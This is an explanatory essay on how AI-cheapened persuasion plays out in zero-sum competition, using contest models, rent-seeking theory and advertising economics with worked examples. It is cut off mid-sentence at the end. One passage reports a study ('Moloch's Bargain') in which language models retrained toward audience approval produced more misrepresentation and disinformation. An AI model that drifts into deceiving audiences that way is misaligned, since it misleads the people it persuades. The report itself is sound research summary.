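# AI efficiency gains and zero-sum competition for attention and persuasion

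## The argument and the terms it uses

Rivals often compete for something that does not grow when they try harder, such as the buyers in a town, the votes in a district, a single job opening, or the hours people have free for reading and watching. AI has lowered the cost of several ways of competing for such prizes, including writing advertisements, choosing who sees them, ranking content and arguing a case. According to an old argument in economics, each rival may spend the saving on competing harder instead of keeping it, and if all of them do, their efforts cancel out.

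### Two sellers and a cheaper advertisement

Suppose two shops in a town sell equally good kettles at the same price. The town has 400 kettle buyers a month, each worth $10 to the shop that wins them. Each shop's share of the buyers equals its share of the advertisements the two shops run. This is the simplest form of the formula economists use for contests. If each shop runs 100 advertisements at $10 apiece, it spends $1,000, wins 200 buyers worth $2,000, and keeps $1,000.

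Now an AI writing tool halves the cost of an advertisement to $5. If both shops stayed at 100 advertisements, each would keep $1,500. But each can also double its output for the money it was spending before, and its monthly profit then depends on what both shops do:

| | The other shop stays at 100 | The other shop doubles to 200 |
|---|---|---|
| This shop stays at 100 | $1,500 | $833 |
| This shop doubles to 200 | $1,667 | $1,000 |

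Each shop earns more by doubling its advertisements, whatever the other does, so both double. Households now receive 400 advertisements a month instead of 200, but each shop still has 200 buyers and keeps $1,000, as it did before the tool arrived. This exact result depends on the assumed rule for how buyers divide, and under another rule the shops might keep part of the saving. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each side's individually best choice leaves both worse off than they could have been by agreement.

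A shop deciding whether to double its advertising looks at its private return. If the other shop doesn't advertise more, 100 more advertisements bring in about 67 more buyers, worth $667, for $500. The social return counts everyone's gains and losses, so the $667 cancels out because the other shop loses the same amount. That leaves $500 of extra work, plus any time the readers lost. Gaining sales that rivals lose is called business stealing, and advertising that only moves buyers between brands is called combative advertising. If the extra advertisements had reached people who would otherwise not have bought a kettle, the result would have been market expansion, meaning sales gained without any loss to rivals.

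The other shop's lost buyers and the readers' lost time are both externalities, which are costs or benefits that fall on people who had no part in the decision. The competition for the 400 buyers is zero-sum because one shop's gain equals the other's loss. Once the cost of the advertisements is counted, the two shops together are worse off. Competition is positive-sum when the effort itself creates something of value. A shop that competes by selling a longer-lasting kettle leaves the town better off, even if the other shop copies the kettle the next day.

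A contest is any competition in which rivals spend effort they cannot recover to raise their chance of winning a prize or their share of it. In a contest, the benefits of a tool are easy to misjudge. A trial that gave the writing tool to only one of the two shops would correctly show that it raised sales by a third. But the equilibrium effect, meaning the effect once all rivals have adopted the tool and adjusted to each other, is zero.

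### What AI does in marketing and in engagement systems

The writing tool in the example stands for a wider set of systems. *Explaining AI marketing* (Rijo, 2026) describes three generations of them that now work side by side. The oldest includes models that bid for advertising space. When a person opens a page with room for an advertisement, a bidding model uses signals such as device, location, time of day and the search query to estimate how likely the person is to buy, then sets a bid based on that estimate. Google's version uses more than 20 signals at each auction. Related models choose the audience. With Meta's system, the advertiser supplies an objective, a budget, a country and some images or text, and the system decides the rest.

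A second generation of tools writes advertisements. Google's text tool drafts them from the advertiser's web page, refreshes them at least every 48 hours, and shows them only when it predicts they will outperform the advertiser's copy. The newest systems are agents, software that finds advertising space and launches campaigns with limited supervision. Some of these tools cut the cost of a message and others make it more effective. In a contest, both have much the same result because both give more persuasion per dollar.

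Engagement systems compete for users' time. Engagement means measured reactions to content, such as clicks, replies and minutes spent. AI raises it mainly by ranking posts and videos to hold each user's attention, and through chatbots that people return to. *AI, Antitrust & Privacy*, an article from the Institute for New Economic Thinking (INET), reports that Meta's AI tools raised average time spent by 8% on Facebook and 6% on Instagram. These figures cover only one company and do not show whether the extra minutes came from a rival app, television or sleep. The case for harm differs a good deal between the three.

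### Five premises

The step from "AI makes persuasion cheaper" to "everyone ends up worse off" needs all of the following:

1. AI makes persuasion cheaper or stronger.
2. Rivals adopt it too.
3. The prize is largely fixed.
4. The extra effort is worth little to the audience.
5. No price or rule limits the extra effort.

In advertising, the first two look fairly safe. Abstaining is expensive. INET cites a UK competition authority estimate that publishers earn around 70% less revenue if they forgo behavioural advertising, which targets individuals using data about them. Abstaining is also getting harder. Rijo reports that OpenAI made automated bidding the default for new groups of ChatGPT advertisements in August 2026, and that Microsoft scheduled the removal of manual limits on the price per click from new automated campaigns for that October.

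Whether the third premise holds depends on the prize. A legislative seat or a single job is strictly fixed, but product sales often are not. The British economist Arthur Pigou gave an example in *The Economics of Welfare*, a founding work on externalities first published in 1920. The Greek government advertised currants on behalf of all its growers without naming any of them, so no grower could use the advertising to take business from another. But Pigou added that the new taste for currants probably came partly at the expense of the taste for something else. How fixed a prize looks therefore depends on how broadly one defines the market.

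Most of the disagreement among economists concerns the fourth premise. Pigou himself granted that without advertising many buyers would never hear of new machines or of life insurance they really needed. Economists have since moved further toward this view. According to Econlib, an online economics library, early critics attacked advertising as monopolistic and wasteful, while defenders answered that it promotes competition and makes information cheaper. Econlib reports that most economists today side with the defenders most of the time. A blanket claim that more persuasion is waste is therefore weak, and the argument has to rest on particular markets where buyers already know what is on offer or receive more messages than they can use.

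As for the fifth, limits on effort do exist. Pigou pointed to barristers, doctors and members of the London Stock Exchange, who had agreed among themselves not to advertise. He also considered taxing or banning competitive advertisements, "if these could be distinguished" from the useful kind, which is as hard to do now as it was then. Prices can also limit effort. Where a platform auctions a fixed number of advertising slots, cheaper copy cannot increase the number of messages. Advertisers may instead bid more for the same slots, in which case the platform collects the saving and the audience notices no difference.

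### Three harms that need separate treatment

Critics of AI persuasion often treat wasted resources, crowded attention and deception as one problem. The kettle shops' problem is waste, since together they spend $2,000 a month to divide a prize worth $4,000. Economists use the term "rent dissipation" for the share of a prize's value that rivals together spend on winning it. Here that share was one half both before and after the AI tool. In money terms, then, the tool did not add to the waste but failed to reduce it, which is a milder complaint than the usual one.

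The number of messages did double, and their cost falls on other people. The economist and political scientist Herbert Simon described the mechanism in a 1971 essay, excerpted in Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload Thoughts from Herb Simon* (2015). Information consumes its recipients' attention, so "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention", and recipients bear most of the cost. Simon used to suggest that friends work out what their newspaper cost them with the reading time included. When senders ignore this cost, they can cause information congestion, in which more messages arrive than people can examine and useful ones are crowded out. A market model in *Generative AI as a Non-Convex Supply Shock* (2026) follows the same logic. In the model, AI-made content lowers prices but also pollutes the market for everyone, and once the pollution is costly enough,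 a further fall in the cost of making such content reduces total welfare.

Both harms can occur without anyone lying. An individually aligned tool is an AI tool that does what its deployer intends, honestly and within the law. The deployer is the firm, campaign or person the tool acts for. Even if both kettle shops used such tools and every advertisement in town accurately described a decent kettle, the waste and the crowding would remain.

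Deception requires a change in the tools themselves. A deployer may instruct a tool to mislead, or training may make it more likely to mislead without anyone asking for that. El and Zou (2025) studied the effect of training in *Moloch's Bargain*. They retrained language models on the sales pitches, campaign statements and posts that simulated audiences preferred, and in most of their comparisons the retrained models produced more misrepresentation, disinformation or other harmful content than before. Competition provides the motive, but the harm comes from what the tool has learned to write, so a developer can look for it by testing one tool at a time.

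Pigou saw that the remedies differ too. Deceptive selling not only cancels a rival's effort but also leads people to buy more of the misdescribed thing, which draws labour and materials away from better uses. Even the first pound spent on deception therefore usually does net damage. Pigou concluded that a tax could not fully cure this and that the law had to prohibit it. A truth-in-advertising law, even perfectly enforced, would not change the position of the kettle shops, because their advertising is combative rather than deceptive. For combative advertising, Pigou was content to consider taxes and agreements among rivals.

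### Where the idea comes from

Soon after advertising became a large business, economists noticed that rival advertisers' efforts cancel each other out. Alfred Marshall complained that most competitive advertisements "waste much of their force in neutralizing the force of rivals" (quoted in Conversable Economist, *The Case For and Against Advertising*, 2012). He did not condemn all advertising. *The Economic Analysis of Advertising* (Bagwell, 2003), a survey of the field, credits him with distinguishing constructive advertising, which tells buyers what exists and where to find it, from combative advertising.

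Pigou turned the complaint into an argument about private and social returns. If two rivals make equal efforts to draw the public away from each other, he wrote, the result is the same as if neither had made any. He compared the spending to national armaments and cited a 1908 memorandum on British railways, whose best-paid officials spent much of their time scheming to win traffic from other lines. He also suspected, though he admitted his grounds were slight, that inefficient firms advertise more than efficient ones because they have more to gain when buyers cannot easily compare. In 1950 Nicholas Kaldor gave another reason why there might be too much advertising. As Bagwell summarises it, readers do not pay for advertisements separately, because the cost is included in the price of the product. Without a separate market where people could show how much advertising they want, nothing guarantees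 that the amount is right. Kaldor thought that most advertising was persuasion by an interested party and a wasteful way to convey a little information.

The theory of rent-seeking came from the study of monopolies and tariffs. In the 1950s, economists estimated that monopoly cost the United States only between 0.01% and 0.07% of national product. *The Origin Rent-Seeking Concept* (Tullock, 2003) recounts the explanation Gordon Tullock published in 1967 for why such estimates were so low. In his example, a firm spends $99 to drive out its competitors and gains a monopoly profit of $100. Its accounts show a profit of $1, so a statistician concludes that the monopoly hardly matters, when the real loss is the $99. Tullock compared this to theft, where the thief and the prospective victim both spend resources on a transfer that creates nothing.

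The name "rent-seeking" came seven years later, from Anne Krueger's *The Political Economy of the Rent-Seeking Society*. It now covers any use of resources to capture existing wealth instead of creating new wealth. In one of her cases, which resembles the kettle shops, some governments gave out import licences in proportion to the size of each firm's factory. Firms with idle machinery therefore had reason to build more of it, even though the total number of licences stayed the same. She estimated that such prizes were worth 7.3% of national income in India in 1964, and that import licences alone were worth about 15% of national product in Turkey in 1968.

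Those figures measure the rents, not what people spent pursuing them. The logic of the trap was clear long before anyone had a good estimate of its size. In an encyclopedia entry on rent-seeking, the economist Henderson points out that Krueger never estimated how much of the rents people used up in pursuing them, and that Tullock himself tentatively held in 1993 that spending on rent-seeking in democracies is not very large.

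AI researchers mostly came to the idea through "Meditations on Moloch", a 2014 essay by the blogger Scott Alexander. It borrows the name of a devouring god from Allen Ginsberg's poem "Howl" for situations in which competition drives everyone to a result that nobody wants. The Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, illustrates the term with scientists who all spend more time on grant applications without increasing the total grant money they receive. El and Zou took the title of their study from Alexander's essay. The term covers both the scientists, who lose only time and may write nothing but the truth, and the models in the study, which learned to mislead.

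## Contest models: what happens when every rival's effort gets cheaper

The two kettle shops could only keep their advertising the same or double it. Economists usually let rivals choose any amount of effort, and they most often predict those choices with a formula that Tullock introduced in 1980. The formula gives the same answer for the kettle shops, but that answer depends on assumptions about the prize, the rivals and the audience.

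### Why the cost of effort drops out

Suppose n rivals compete for a prize worth V. Rival i chooses an effort xᵢ, such as a number of advertisements, and pays c for each unit of it. Its chance of winning is

xᵢʳ / (x₁ʳ + x₂ʳ + … + xₙʳ)

For a prize that rivals can split, such as a month's kettle sales, the same expression gives each rival's share. The exponent r, the contest's decisiveness, measures how strongly a lead in effort raises the chance of winning. If r is 0, effort makes no difference. If r is 1, a rival that runs two thirds of the advertisements wins two thirds of the time. Higher values favour the leader more. In the first example in Corchón's survey, *The theory of contests*, two political parties buy advertising to win office, and r is 1.

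A rival's expected profit is its chance of winning times V, minus c times its effort. It adds effort until the last unit brings in exactly what it costs. If S stands for the sum in the denominator above, that condition is

rV · xᵢʳ⁻¹ · (S − xᵢʳ) / S² = c

Identical rivals all choose the same effort x, so S equals n·xʳ and the condition shrinks to rV(n − 1)/(n²x) = c. Solving for x, and then multiplying by c and by n, gives

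effort of each rival = rV(n − 1) / (n²c)

total spending = rV(n − 1) / n

The unit cost c appears in the first line but not in the second. If c halves, every rival doubles its effort and spends the same amount as before. Rent dissipation is r(n − 1)/n, which is one half when n = 2 and r = 1, as it was for the kettle shops.

If two rivals compete for a prize of 100, with r equal to 1 and a unit cost of 1, each makes 25 units of effort, spends 25, wins half the time and nets 25 on average. When the unit cost falls to ½, each makes 50 units of effort but still spends 25 and nets 25.

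This is because only the ratio between efforts matters in this formula. The odds are the same whether effort is counted in hours or minutes. Corchón lists this property among those that single out the formula. A tool that halves everyone's costs has the same effect as a change of units. The result also holds when each extra unit of effort costs more than the last. Reichel's *Two-Stage Asymmetric Tullock Contests with Cost Shifters and Endogenous Continuation Decision* (2025) models a triathlon in which doubling one's effort quadruples its cost. When the athletes are identical, the cost parameter again drops out, and the dissipated share is ½(n − 1)/n.

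The argument so far assumes that the ratio of efforts decides the contest, but Corchón also describes rules under which the difference does. Suppose each message that one side sends beyond the other's total raises its chance of winning by 0.75 percentage points, which is worth 0.75 when the prize is 100. At a unit cost of 1, nobody sends anything and each rival nets 50. At a unit cost of ½, a first message earns more than it costs, so staying silent is no longer an equilibrium. In this example, cheaper effort starts a contest that didn't exist before and leaves the rivals worse off. Corchón calls such rules problematic because the odds depend on the units of measurement. But an audience might respond to differences, and we can't determine whether it does from algebra alone.

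### Paying for a tool that helps neither side

So far the tool has been free and both rivals have had it. Now a supplier charges a fee for it, and each rival sees whether the other has bought it before choosing how much effort to make. If only one rival buys the tool, that rival makes twice as much effort as the other and wins two thirds of the time. Each spends 22.2, so the buyer nets 44.4 before the fee and the other nets 11.1.

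| Net to this rival | The other goes without | The other adopts |
|---|---|---|
| This rival goes without | 25 | 11.1 |
| This rival adopts | 44.4 minus the fee | 25 minus the fee |

The first rival to adopt gains 19.4 before the fee. The second gains 13.9, but this gain is purely defensive, since it only restores its payoff from 11.1 to 25. If the fee is below 13.9, each rival does better by adopting, whatever the other does. Both therefore adopt, and both end up worse off than before by the amount of the fee. If the fee is between 13.9 and 19.4, only one adopts, and above 19.4 neither does.

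A better tool leaves the rivals worse off. If it cuts costs by 90% instead of 50%, a rival without it nets only 0.8 against an adopter, so each will pay up to 24.2 out of its 25 to avoid being the one without it. The supplier can then collect nearly everything the two would have earned, even though the tool gives neither an advantage once both have it.

In this model, the fee is the only thing that harms the rivals. If several suppliers sell equally good tools, competition should push the fee down towards what the tool costs to run, which reduces the rivals' loss. A single supplier with a clear lead could keep the fee higher. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) raises a political version of this worry, that even with perfectly equal access, power could flow to the suppliers of persuasive AI instead of its users. That worry is about influence, which a supplier could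 exert through the model's training without charging anyone more.

### When a lead in effort counts for more

Total spending does change if AI alters the decisiveness of the contest. With two rivals and a prize of 100, the formula gives the following:

| Decisiveness r | Chance of winning with twice the rival's effort | Total spending | Each nets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 59% | 25 | 37.5 |
| 1 | 67% | 50 | 25 |
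| 1.5 | 74% | 75 | 12.5 |
| 2 | 80% | 100 | 0 |

Better targeting might raise r. When advertisements reach people mostly at random, much of the outcome depends on luck. If both sides can find the same undecided buyers, the side that advertises more may win them more reliably. Raising r from 1 to 1.5 would increase total spending from 50 to 75 and halve what each rival keeps, even if the targeting tool were free.

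But better targeting doesn't necessarily raise r. If it makes every advertisement twice as effective for both sides, that is equivalent to halving the unit cost, and nothing changes. If people stop responding after the first few messages, extra effort counts for less and r falls. The claim that AI raises r by improving targeting is a conjecture that needs its own evidence.

There is a second route to the same harm, which I find more plausible for written material.

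*How Wasteful is Signaling?* (Frankel and Kartik, 2026) gives the dissipated share as (1/γ)(n − 1)/n when r is 1 and costs rise with effort to the power γ. In this formula, a uniform fall in costs doesn't hurt the rivals, but a fall in γ does, because it makes effort easier to scale up. For a team of copywriters, γ is probably above 1, because the fortieth version of an advertisement means overtime or another hire. For a language model, the fortieth version costs about as much as the first, so γ is close to 1. If γ falls from 2 to 1, two rivals competing for a prize worth 100 go from spending 25 in total to spending 50, and each nets 25 instead of 37.5.

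The formula for effort stops working when r is too high. It describes a pure equilibrium, in which each rival settles on one fixed effort instead of randomising. Corchón proves that exactly one such equilibrium exists when r is at most 1. For n identical rivals, the symmetric equilibrium exists up to r = n/(n − 1), which is 2 for two rivals and 1.5 for three. At that limit they spend the entire prize between them. Beyond it, each would lose money on average by following the formula, so any one of them would do better to quit. *The Complexity of Tullock Contests* (2024) proves that no pure equilibrium exists once r exceeds 2 for every contestant.

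In the extreme case, the all-pay auction, the highest effort always wins and the losers still pay. No fixed pair of efforts is stable. If the two sides tie, either can win by adding a little, and if one side is far ahead, it can save money by cutting back. Two equal rivals therefore randomise, each spending any amount from 0 to 100 with equal likelihood. On average, they spend 100 between them and make no net gain. *From Monopoly to Competition* (2021) gives the general result that expected profit is zero for two or more rivals when r is at least 2.

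Average spending doesn't depend on the cost of effort here either, but the incentives to adopt the tool are different. A rival without the tool will never spend more than 100, which buys 100 units of effort. The adopter can match that for 50, so it nets 50 and the other nets nothing. Once both have the tool, both net nothing. A rival that has fallen behind therefore gains nothing by catching up and won't pay for the tool. Both sides are trapped into paying for it only in a contest where the weaker side still has some chance.

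### Prizes that grow, unequal rivals, entry and caps

The usual reply to the claim that advertising is wasted is that it expands the market. Corchón's version of the model includes this effect by adding a fixed amount to the prize for each unit of total effort. Suppose the prize starts at 100 and each unit of effort adds ¼. At a unit cost of 1, the two rivals spend 67 in total and the prize grows to 117. When the unit cost halves, they spend 100 and the prize grows to 150. Total spending is no longer constant, but each rival still nets 25.

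This happens because the rivals share the growth in proportion to their efforts, so each gets back ¼ for every unit of its own effort. That return works like a discount on the unit cost, and the rivals compete it away as they would any other discount. They keep some of the gain only if expansion has diminishing returns. If the prize is 100 plus four times the square root of total effort, halving the cost raises each rival's net payoff from 29.4 to 31.7. Any larger benefit goes to people outside the contest, such as buyers who learn of a product they want. So flat profits after firms adopted AI would not show that their advertising was worthless.

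Inequality between rivals does not by itself change the main result. *Guiding Worker Self-Selection in Crowdsourcing Contests* (Thach, Chan and colleagues, 2026) sets out the equilibrium for rivals who value the prize differently. Differences in cost have the same effect as differences in value, because only the ratio of value to cost matters. If everyone's costs halve, the ratios between rivals don't change, and neither does spending.

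Total spending changes when an AI tool helps some rivals more than others. Suppose two firms compete for a prize worth 100, and one firm's unit cost is a quarter of the other's. The stronger firm wins 80% of the time and nets 64, the weaker firm nets 4, and together they spend 32. If the tool brings the weaker firm's cost down to the stronger firm's, total spending rises to 50 and each firm nets 25. The weaker firm gains, but their joint earnings fall from 68 to 50 because firms spend more in close contests than in lopsided ones. A tool that widened the gap would reduce total spending.

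A tool that narrows cost gaps between rivals can also bring in firms that used to stay out. With two firms at a unit cost of 1, a third competes only if its unit cost is below 2. At a unit cost of 3, it stays out and the other two net 25 each. If AI lowers its unit cost to 1, all three compete, total spending rises from 50 to 67, and each nets 11.

Cheaper entry has a similar effect among equals. Suppose the prize is worth 100. If it costs 6.25 to take part, four rivals enter, spending 75 on the contest and 25 on entry. If AI cuts the entry cost to 1, ten rivals enter, spending 90 on the contest and 10 on entry. The rivals use up the whole prize in both cases, but the judges now have ten entries to examine instead of four. Research funding may already look like this. *Optimal Large-Contest Design* (2026) mentions a surge in proposals that others have linked to AI. It says AI might bring the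 cost of effort close to zero, but leaves the analysis to future work.

A cap lets rivals keep the savings from cheaper effort if it limits the amount of effort rather than spending. If a rule holds each side to 25 messages, halving the unit cost cuts each side's spending from 25 to 12.5 and raises its net to 37.5. A spending limit of 25 saves nothing, because each side can still spend 25 and now gets 50 messages for it. Campaign finance laws that limit spending may therefore restrain AI-assisted persuasion less than they restrained earlier persuasion, while a limit on the number of applications per person would remain as effective as before.

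How much of a prize's value rivals spend competing for it also depends on the order of moves. *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* (2026) studies contests that consist of a series of battles, such as a best-of-seven match. An early lead discourages the other side, so rivals spend less than the full value of the prize in any nontrivial contest of this kind. *Optimal Sequential Contests* (2018), by contrast, reports that when rivals move one after another, even a few of them use up almost all of the prize's value.

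### How much of the spending is really lost

Rivals who spend 50 on a prize of 100 lose that 50, but whether society loses it too depends on who receives the money. A copywriter's afternoon or an hour of computing is a loss to society because it could have gone to something else. But when a platform charges for an advertising slot that costs it almost nothing to provide, most of the fee is a transfer from the advertiser to the platform. Hillman and Long (2017), in *Rent Seeking*, make the same distinction in Tullock's example of theft, where the loss is the effort would-be thieves put in beforehand, not the money that changes hands.

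Suppose each of the two rivals spends 10 of its 25 on labour and computing and 15 on advertising slots, and the platform keeps 12 of that 15 as profit. Of the 50 they spend together, 26 is real cost and 24 is a transfer to the platform. Now an AI tool cuts each rival's labour and computing to 2, and the rivals bid the other 8 into the price of the same slots. They still spend 50 and are no better off, but the real cost has fallen to 10 and the platform's profit has risen to 40. Waste can therefore fall a lot even if advertising budgets stay constant. The adoption fee is also mostly a transfer if the tool costs little to run.

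However, the platform's profit is itself a prize. Hillman and Long note that Tullock in 1967, Krueger in 1974 and the legal scholar Richard Posner in 1975 all assumed that rivals spend the full value of a rent pursuing it. If so, the platform's 40 is also lost, because firms will have spent that much trying to become the platform.

Tullock later came to think that rivals spend far less than the full value of the prize, and he offered two explanations. Democratic governments have to grant favours indirectly, because voters punish open gifts. And many rent-seekers are groups pursuing a benefit that all their members will share, which weakens each member's reason to contribute. Both explanations fit lobbying better than advertising, because a shop that wins a customer keeps the whole profit and needs nobody's permission. His later view is therefore weak grounds for expecting little waste in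 commercial persuasion.

The loss from a contest is hard to measure directly because, according to Hillman and Long, the resources people use are mostly unobservable and winners tend to credit their own competence. Economists have therefore often used contest models to estimate the loss, so their estimates depend on the value of r they assume. People also may not behave as the models predict. In laboratory Tullock contests, they tend to spend more than the equilibrium amount.

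### Models that include AI explicitly

Zhang (2025), in *AI-Enabled Rent-Seeking*, models a market's transparency as a number between 0 and 1. In each period, AI raises transparency by a fixed amount γ (not the cost exponent above), and rent-seeking, such as spreading fake content, lowers it by δ per unit of average effort. Transparency stops changing when average effort equals γ/δ, where the two effects balance, and Zhang presents this as the equilibrium.

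The long-run level of rent-seeking, γ/δ, comes from the transparency equation alone, so it does not depend on the rivals' costs and rewards. Taken literally, it implies that AI that does more for transparency brings more rent-seeking in the long run. It also implies that a tax on rent-seeking would leave the long-run level unchanged, although Zhang argues that a tax would reduce it. In the paper's simulation, which adds detection, fines and loss of reputation, rent-seeking instead falls almost to zero and transparency rises nearly to its ceiling of 1. That result shows only that large enough penalties deter simulated manipulators. Zhang acknowledges having no large dataset for setting the parameters, so the paper offers no evidence on whether AI increases rent-seeking.

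*Hope, Signals, and Silicon* (2025) is closer to the adoption game. It concerns pre-doctoral research assistants, who work for professors hoping for a good placement afterwards. Each professor wants to place their own assistant and can escalate by adopting AI. Each does better by escalating whatever the others do, so they all escalate, the standard for a good signal rises, and the outcome is worse than if nobody had. The assistants gain nothing either, because pay or workload adjusts until the job is no better than their alternatives. This follows when placement depends on how an assistant compares with the others. If the additional research were valuable enough in itself, the same race could leave people better off.

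In job applications and exams, unlike in advertising, the audience wants the contest to reveal who is better. In Frankel and Kartik's main model, candidates know their own ability, and abler candidates find effort easier, so their effort reveals their ability. Candidates lose a share β/(β + σ) of the benefit to signalling, where β measures how steeply rewards rise with perceived ability and σ measures how quickly effort gets easier as ability rises. In the textbook case both equal 1 and half the benefit is lost. The overall difficulty of the signal doesn't affect this share, much as c drops out of the Tullock formula. If writing a polished essay becomes easier for everyone in the same proportion, candidates do more until differences in how hard they find it separate them as before.

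Making effort uniformly cheaper therefore does not change the share wasted in either model, even though their foundations are quite different. Both results depend on the reduction being uniform. If AI helps weaker candidates more, σ falls, and a fall from 1 to ½ raises the wasted share from one half to two thirds.

In *Performance Manipulation*, Qiu, Yu and Xu (2026) ask what happens when AI removes abler contestants' advantage altogether. In their model, a contestant divides effort between creative work, which yields more for people with greater ability, and mechanistic work such as boilerplate code, which yields the same for everyone. AI raises the return only to mechanistic work. An employer sees the overall score but can't tell how the contestant produced it.

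When AI is weak, everyone does some creative work, abler people score higher, and the employer can rank them. When AI is strong enough, mechanistic work crowds out everyone's creative work. A given score then takes every contestant the same effort, so the employer can no longer infer ability from it. When AI is moderately strong, the ablest contestants still stand out, but the less able become indistinguishable from one another. When people compete for a prize rather than work alone, the least able add only mechanistic work, termed "performance manipulation" in the paper, while abler contestants add creative work too.

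Qiu and colleagues tested parts of the model on 28 Kaggle machine-learning competitions from 2010 to 2021. They used a language model to count creative and mechanistic techniques in about 1,500 shared scripts. After adjustment for differences between competitions, expert coders used 0.41 more creative techniques per script than others (the average was 0.94) and about the same number of mechanistic ones. Experts' scores were 3.6 percentage points higher.

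These data fit the assumption that ability matters more for creative work, but the evidence is limited. Only about 3% of entries came with shared code, and a stronger language model gave the same label to just 63% of the techniques that the first had labelled creative. More importantly, every competition took place before ChatGPT, so the data contain no case of strong AI. The prediction that scores will stop revealing ability rests entirely on the assumption that AI helps mechanistic work and leaves creative work alone. Much of the support cited for this assumption comes from 2023 studies of GPT-4-era systems, and newer models do more of what the paper counts as creative. If AI also raised the return to creative work, and most for the ablest people, contests could become better at revealing ability.

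As a remedy, Qiu and colleagues recommend prizes that favour the top ranks more steeply, because these draw creative effort from more contestants. But Frankel and Kartik find that concentrating the reward in fewer prizes increases the share of its value that candidates use up in competing. An employer who wants one outstanding hire might gladly accept this, since the applicants bear most of the loss.

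## Models of advertising and crowded attention

The contest formula calculates each seller's share of buyers from how much the sellers advertise, but it leaves out how advertisements affect the people who see them. Cheaper advertising can hurt sellers while helping buyers, for example through lower prices or better information. Whether everyone ends up worse off therefore depends on how advertisements affect buyers and how many advertisements buyers have time to read.

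### Information, persuasion or part of the product

Economists have three main accounts of advertising. On the informative view, people learn from an advertisement that a product exists, what it costs or whether it suits them. On the persuasive view, the advertisement changes what they want. On the complementary view, people consume the advertisement along with the product, as when a well-advertised brand gives the buyer some prestige.

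Suppose a woman sees an advertisement and pays $55 for a watch that costs $45 to make. The advertising cost $3 per sale.

| View | What the advertisement did | Worth of the watch to her | Total gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informative | Told her about a watch she would always have liked | $60 | $12 gain |
| Persuasive, judged by her earlier tastes | Talked her into it | $40 | $8 loss |
| Complementary | Added $20 of prestige to a $40 watch | $60 | $12 gain |

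The seller's accounts are the same in all three cases, so counting sales in a trial can't show which one occurred. Both gains also assume that the buyer would otherwise have bought nothing. If the advertisement only took the sale from an equally good watch that cost the same to make, the total is a $3 loss on any view. Experiments that measure rivals' losses therefore matter more to the argument than those that measure only the advertiser's gains.

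On the informative view, there can be too much advertising or too little. In a 1984 model by Gene Grossman and Carl Shapiro, an extra advertisement takes customers from other firms but also gives consumers a benefit that the advertiser has no reason to count. According to *Information Congestion* (Anderson and de Palma, 2003), firms in this model advertise too much if the harm to rivals exceeds the benefit to consumers, and too little if the benefit is larger. In an earlier model by Gerard Butters, these two effects cancel exactly.

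Avinash Dixit and Victor Norman argued in 1978 that firms do too much persuasive advertising, even judged by the tastes it creates. Suppose a monopolist has chosen the most profitable amount of advertising. Cutting that amount slightly barely reduces its profit, because profit is flat near its peak. If the cut also lowers the price a little, buyers save on every unit and gain more than the firm loses. This argument works only if advertising raises prices. It also holds tastes fixed when comparing outcomes, so it leaves out any pleasure the advertisement itself adds.

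Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy's 1993 model treats advertisements as goods, or as "bads" when people dislike them, and holds tastes constant. In their model, an advertisement that makes someone enjoy a watch more creates value, just as a better strap would. The weakness of this view is that it can justify almost any successful advertisement, since one can always attribute a higher willingness to pay to extra enjoyment.

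### When combative advertising lowers prices

In *A Theory of Combative Advertising*, Chen, Joshi and colleagues (2006) asked whether advertising that only moves buyers between brands must raise prices. Their model has two firms at opposite ends of a street. Buyers stand along the street according to their tastes, so a buyer in the middle likes both brands equally. Everybody buys one unit, so advertising cannot expand the market. The firms first choose how much to advertise and then set prices. Each firm's advertising pulls buyers towards its end of the street, with diminishing returns.

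If both firms advertise equally, the average buyer stays in the middle, but the buyers may bunch together or spread apart. This determines the price each firm charges:

price = t / (density of buyers in the middle)

Here t measures how much buyers dislike a product that doesn't match their tastes, and the density is 1 when nobody advertises. Buyers in the middle will switch brands for a small discount, so the more of them there are, the more a firm gains by undercutting its rival.

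The outcome depends on how strongly buyers respond to advertising. In two of the paper's examples, advertising costs nothing and both firms advertise at about 95% of the maximum level. When buyers respond weakly, they see merit in both brands, and their preferences cluster midway between the two. Prices fall by about 10%, and profits also fall. Both firms would be better off if neither advertised, but neither gains by stopping alone. When buyers respond strongly, many become loyal to one brand, few remain in between, and prices rise by about 28%.

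The effect of advertising costs also depends on how strongly buyers respond. If they respond weakly, cheaper advertising leads firms to advertise more and compete harder on price, so profits fall. If they respond strongly, it raises profits. Firms' profits don't measure how buyers are doing in either case, since AI tools that leave sellers worse off may have lowered prices, and tools that sellers welcome may have raised them.

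Chen and colleagues tested whether commercials can make people more indifferent between brands. They asked 164 undergraduates to divide 100 points between two brands in each of five product categories, before and after watching television commercials for both. Preferences moved towards the middle for cars and credit cards, and less clearly for toothpaste, but moved apart for batteries. For courier services, they moved towards the middle on the simplest measure, but that measure can pick up chance variation in people's answers.

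The researchers then used the answers to calculate the prices the firms would set, which fell by 24% for BMW and 15% for Audi. The experiment therefore supports the first step, that rival advertisements can bring preferences closer together. It doesn't show that real prices fell, and one viewing in a laboratory differs greatly from years of heavy advertising.

### More messages than anyone can read

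The models so far assume that buyers take in every advertisement. Under information congestion, buyers receive more advertisements than they can take in, so even firms that sell entirely different things compete for attention. A plumber's leaflet can cause a buyer to miss a dentist's.

*Information Overload in a Network of Targeted Communication* (Van Zandt, 2004) studies senders who know something about the people they write to. Suppose a garden shop and a bicycle shop can each write to a gardener and a cyclist, and each person reads only one message, chosen at random. A shop earns $10 if its natural customer reads its message and $2 if the other person does.

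If a message costs $1.20, each shop writes only to its natural customer, because writing to the other person would bring in only $1 on average, half of $2. Each natural customer receives one message and reads it, so each shop nets $8.80.

If AI cuts the cost of a message to 50 cents, messaging the other person becomes profitable too, so both shops do it. The gardener and the cyclist then each read the message that suits them only half the time. Each shop earns an average of $5 from its natural customer and $1 from the other, spends $1 on messages, and nets $5, which is $3.80 less than before.

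A tax of 70 cents per message would restore the old result, and the shops would gain from it even if the government kept the money. The tax shifts the sorting from recipients to senders, who can do it better because they know what their messages contain. Van Zandt finds that when messages are cheap, a tax benefits every sender if the government returns the revenue to them or if they know enough about the recipients. The working-paper version of *Information Overload in a Network of Targeted Communication* reports that more expensive messages benefit most recipients, but not all.

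Anderson and de Palma added the reader's decision about how much to read. Suppose n sellers each send one message and the reader examines φ of them at random. The chance that the reader examines a particular message is φ/n. Sellers keep joining until the least profitable one just breaks even:

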